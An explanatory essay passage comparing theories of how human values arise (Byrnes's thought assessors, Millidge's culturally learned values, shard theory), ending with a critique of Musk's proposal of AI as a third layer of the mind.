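If goals such as earning a colleague's respect come from innate reward, the hypothalamus must somehow respond to a concept it cannot represent. Adam Marblestone, a neuroscientist who explains Byrnes's theory in Asterisk, gives the example of making an embarrassing mistake in front of a scientist he admires. Evolution could not have built in a circuit for "admired scientist", or specified in advance which cortical neurons would come to represent one.

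Byrnes's proposed solution is a set of circuits that he calls thought assessors. He expects to find most of them in the striatum and neighbouring structures. They work as follows:

1. The cortex produces a thought, such as a plan to eat a slice of cake.
2. Each assessor receives signals from many cortical neurons and predicts one particular innate response. One might predict salivation, another goosebumps or crying, and another how good or bad the thought will turn out to be overall.
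3. The hypothalamus and brainstem combine these predictions with their own information about the body, such as whether the person feels sick.
4. If the result is favourable, the thought persists and can lead to action. If not, the cortex drops it and produces another.
5. When an innate response actually occurs, it corrects the assessor that predicted it.

Suppose someone tries an unfamiliar cake. The salivation assessor predicts a response of 0.2, and the actual response is 0.9. If the assessor corrects half of its error each time, its next prediction will be 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.55. From then on, just thinking about the cake will produce a fairly strong prediction, which the brainstem can use even though it still has no concept of cake.

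In this scheme, the cortex can learn about cakes and colleagues by prediction, and reward matters because of what the assessors learn. The scheme therefore fits the view that dopamine trains only the striatum. It differs from the standard account of dopamine because each assessor learns from its own error. Marblestone reports that Byrnes expects hundreds or even thousands of assessors.

Marblestone uses laughter to show how an innate response could come to depend on abstract ideas. Circuits in the hypothalamus may trigger laughter when an animal senses mild signs of danger but is basically safe, as in tickling or play fighting. An assessor that learns to predict this response could gradually extend it from peekaboo to jokes about awkward social situations.

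Two findings make the theory more plausible. A 2023 survey of the mouse brain by Fei Chen and colleagues found a disproportionate number of cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, as Marblestone would expect if evolution had built many specific rules into those regions. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different compartments of a learning centre, so a brain can train several predictors with separate signals.

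Songbirds are the closest example of the link that Byrnes needs. Evolution could not have specified the song that a young bird memorizes, yet the bird's dopamine neurons signal errors when it tries to match that song. Marblestone adds that these error signals fade when the bird sings to a potential mate, so the same learned comparison can matter more or less depending on the situation.

None of this shows that thought assessors exist. Many cell types in the hypothalamus could control reflexes and hormone release without training the striatum, and a fly's learning centre is very different from whatever produces shame in humans. Marblestone says that Byrnes's ideas about the anatomy and specific social instincts still lack biological and computational detail, and that testing them properly could require large brain-mapping projects.

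A smaller experiment might test a single assessor. Experimenters could look for striatal neurons that predict one innate response, such as salivation, whatever the animal's overall reward. If they then changed that response without changing the reward, the neurons' predictions should change too, while the activity of neurons that tracked only value would stay the same.

The theory also assumes that the cortex starts with almost no useful content. According to Byrnes, many evolutionary psychologists would strongly disagree, as would researchers who think evolution gives the cortex something like pretraining. If some cortical concepts are partly innate, drives could connect to them more directly, and the brain would need fewer assessors.

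### Values that come from culture

Beren Millidge (2023) argues in *Computational anatomy of human values* that human values are mainly concepts expressed in language and are only loosely connected to innate drives. On his account, the cortex learns these concepts from the surrounding culture by prediction. He calls the essay speculative and "almost certainly incorrect in many aspects".

Millidge argues that a person who is warm, safe and well fed gets few strong innate rewards, so drives give them little guidance in deciding what to do. He thinks that people then fall back on what their culture has taught them to expect of someone in their position. The prefrontal cortex can work out what a good parent or a loyal friend would do in that situation and build a plan around the answer. He believes that this can bypass reward learning altogether.

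Learned concepts can also change the reward signal. The regions that contain dopamine neurons receive input from the cortex, so a thought about fairness could lead to dopamine release, which would train the brain to think and act fairly. Millidge suggests that value also spreads between concepts that often occur together. Someone who approves of one policy and constantly hears it mentioned alongside another comes to associate the two, and starts to approve of the second as well. This could explain why opinions on logically unrelated political issues tend to go together.

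Byrnes and Millidge disagree about where goals come from, but this disagreement does not follow from their views on dopamine. Millidge considers values only loosely tied to drives, even though he thinks that dopamine trains the prefrontal cortex directly. Byrnes thinks that most of the cortex learns by prediction, yet he traces every desire to an innate reward.

Millidge and Byrnes disagree less than this suggests. In Millidge's account, a new value becomes motivating partly through its association with words like "good", which already have a positive value, and partly because other people approve when someone acts on it. Byrnes would say that approval is rewarding because of an innate social drive. Both can therefore agree that culture supplies most of the content of a value such as honesty, and that reward helps make people care about it.

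The main disagreement is over plans that are supposed to bypass reward. Patients with auto-activation deficit still know what people expect of them, but they don't act until someone prompts them. If that knowledge could produce action by itself, they should act without prompting. This counts against the strongest form of Millidge's proposal, though not decisively, because damage to the basal ganglia might prevent people from starting any plan, including one that did not come from reward.

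Shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed in 2022, lies between these positions. According to *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary by the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a value is an influence on decisions that becomes active in certain situations, and Pope and Turner call each such influence a shard. For example, when a friend smiles at someone's joke, the reward strengthens the thoughts that led to the joke. After many such events, the person has a shard that favours spending time with friends.

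Reward causes the shard to form but need not be its aim. Someone with a friendship shard wants to see their friend, and might refuse a drug that produced the same feeling without the friend. This qualifies Musk's picture, in which the cortex is always trying to make the limbic system happy. A habit of caring about friends could begin with reward and then guide behaviour for years, even when it brought no reward.

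Pope and Turner think that fairly crude innate reward circuits are enough to start the process, whereas Byrnes suspects that social instincts depend on many specialized ones. Experiments on the hypothalamus could help decide between these views. Shard theory is harder to test, because it does not specify how to recognize a shard in a recording of brain activity or tell where one ends and another begins.

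### Musk's third layer

Drives influence the cortex because the basal ganglia help select which of its plans go ahead, and because rewards train the circuits that do the selecting. This doesn't take much bandwidth, since a dopamine signal can train the striatum even if it carries only a single number. Musk hopes that AI could become a third layer of the mind, serving the cortex and limbic system much as he thinks the cortex serves the limbic system. He told the Lex Fridman Podcast that phones and computers already form such a layer, and in the Singju Post transcript he says that the cortex and the AI need enough bandwidth between them to keep from separating. But a very fast connection could give a person access to an AI's output without giving their needs any influence over what the AI does. For the comparison to hold, the connection would have to let the person's own evaluations either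 select among the AI's possible actions or train the system that chooses them.
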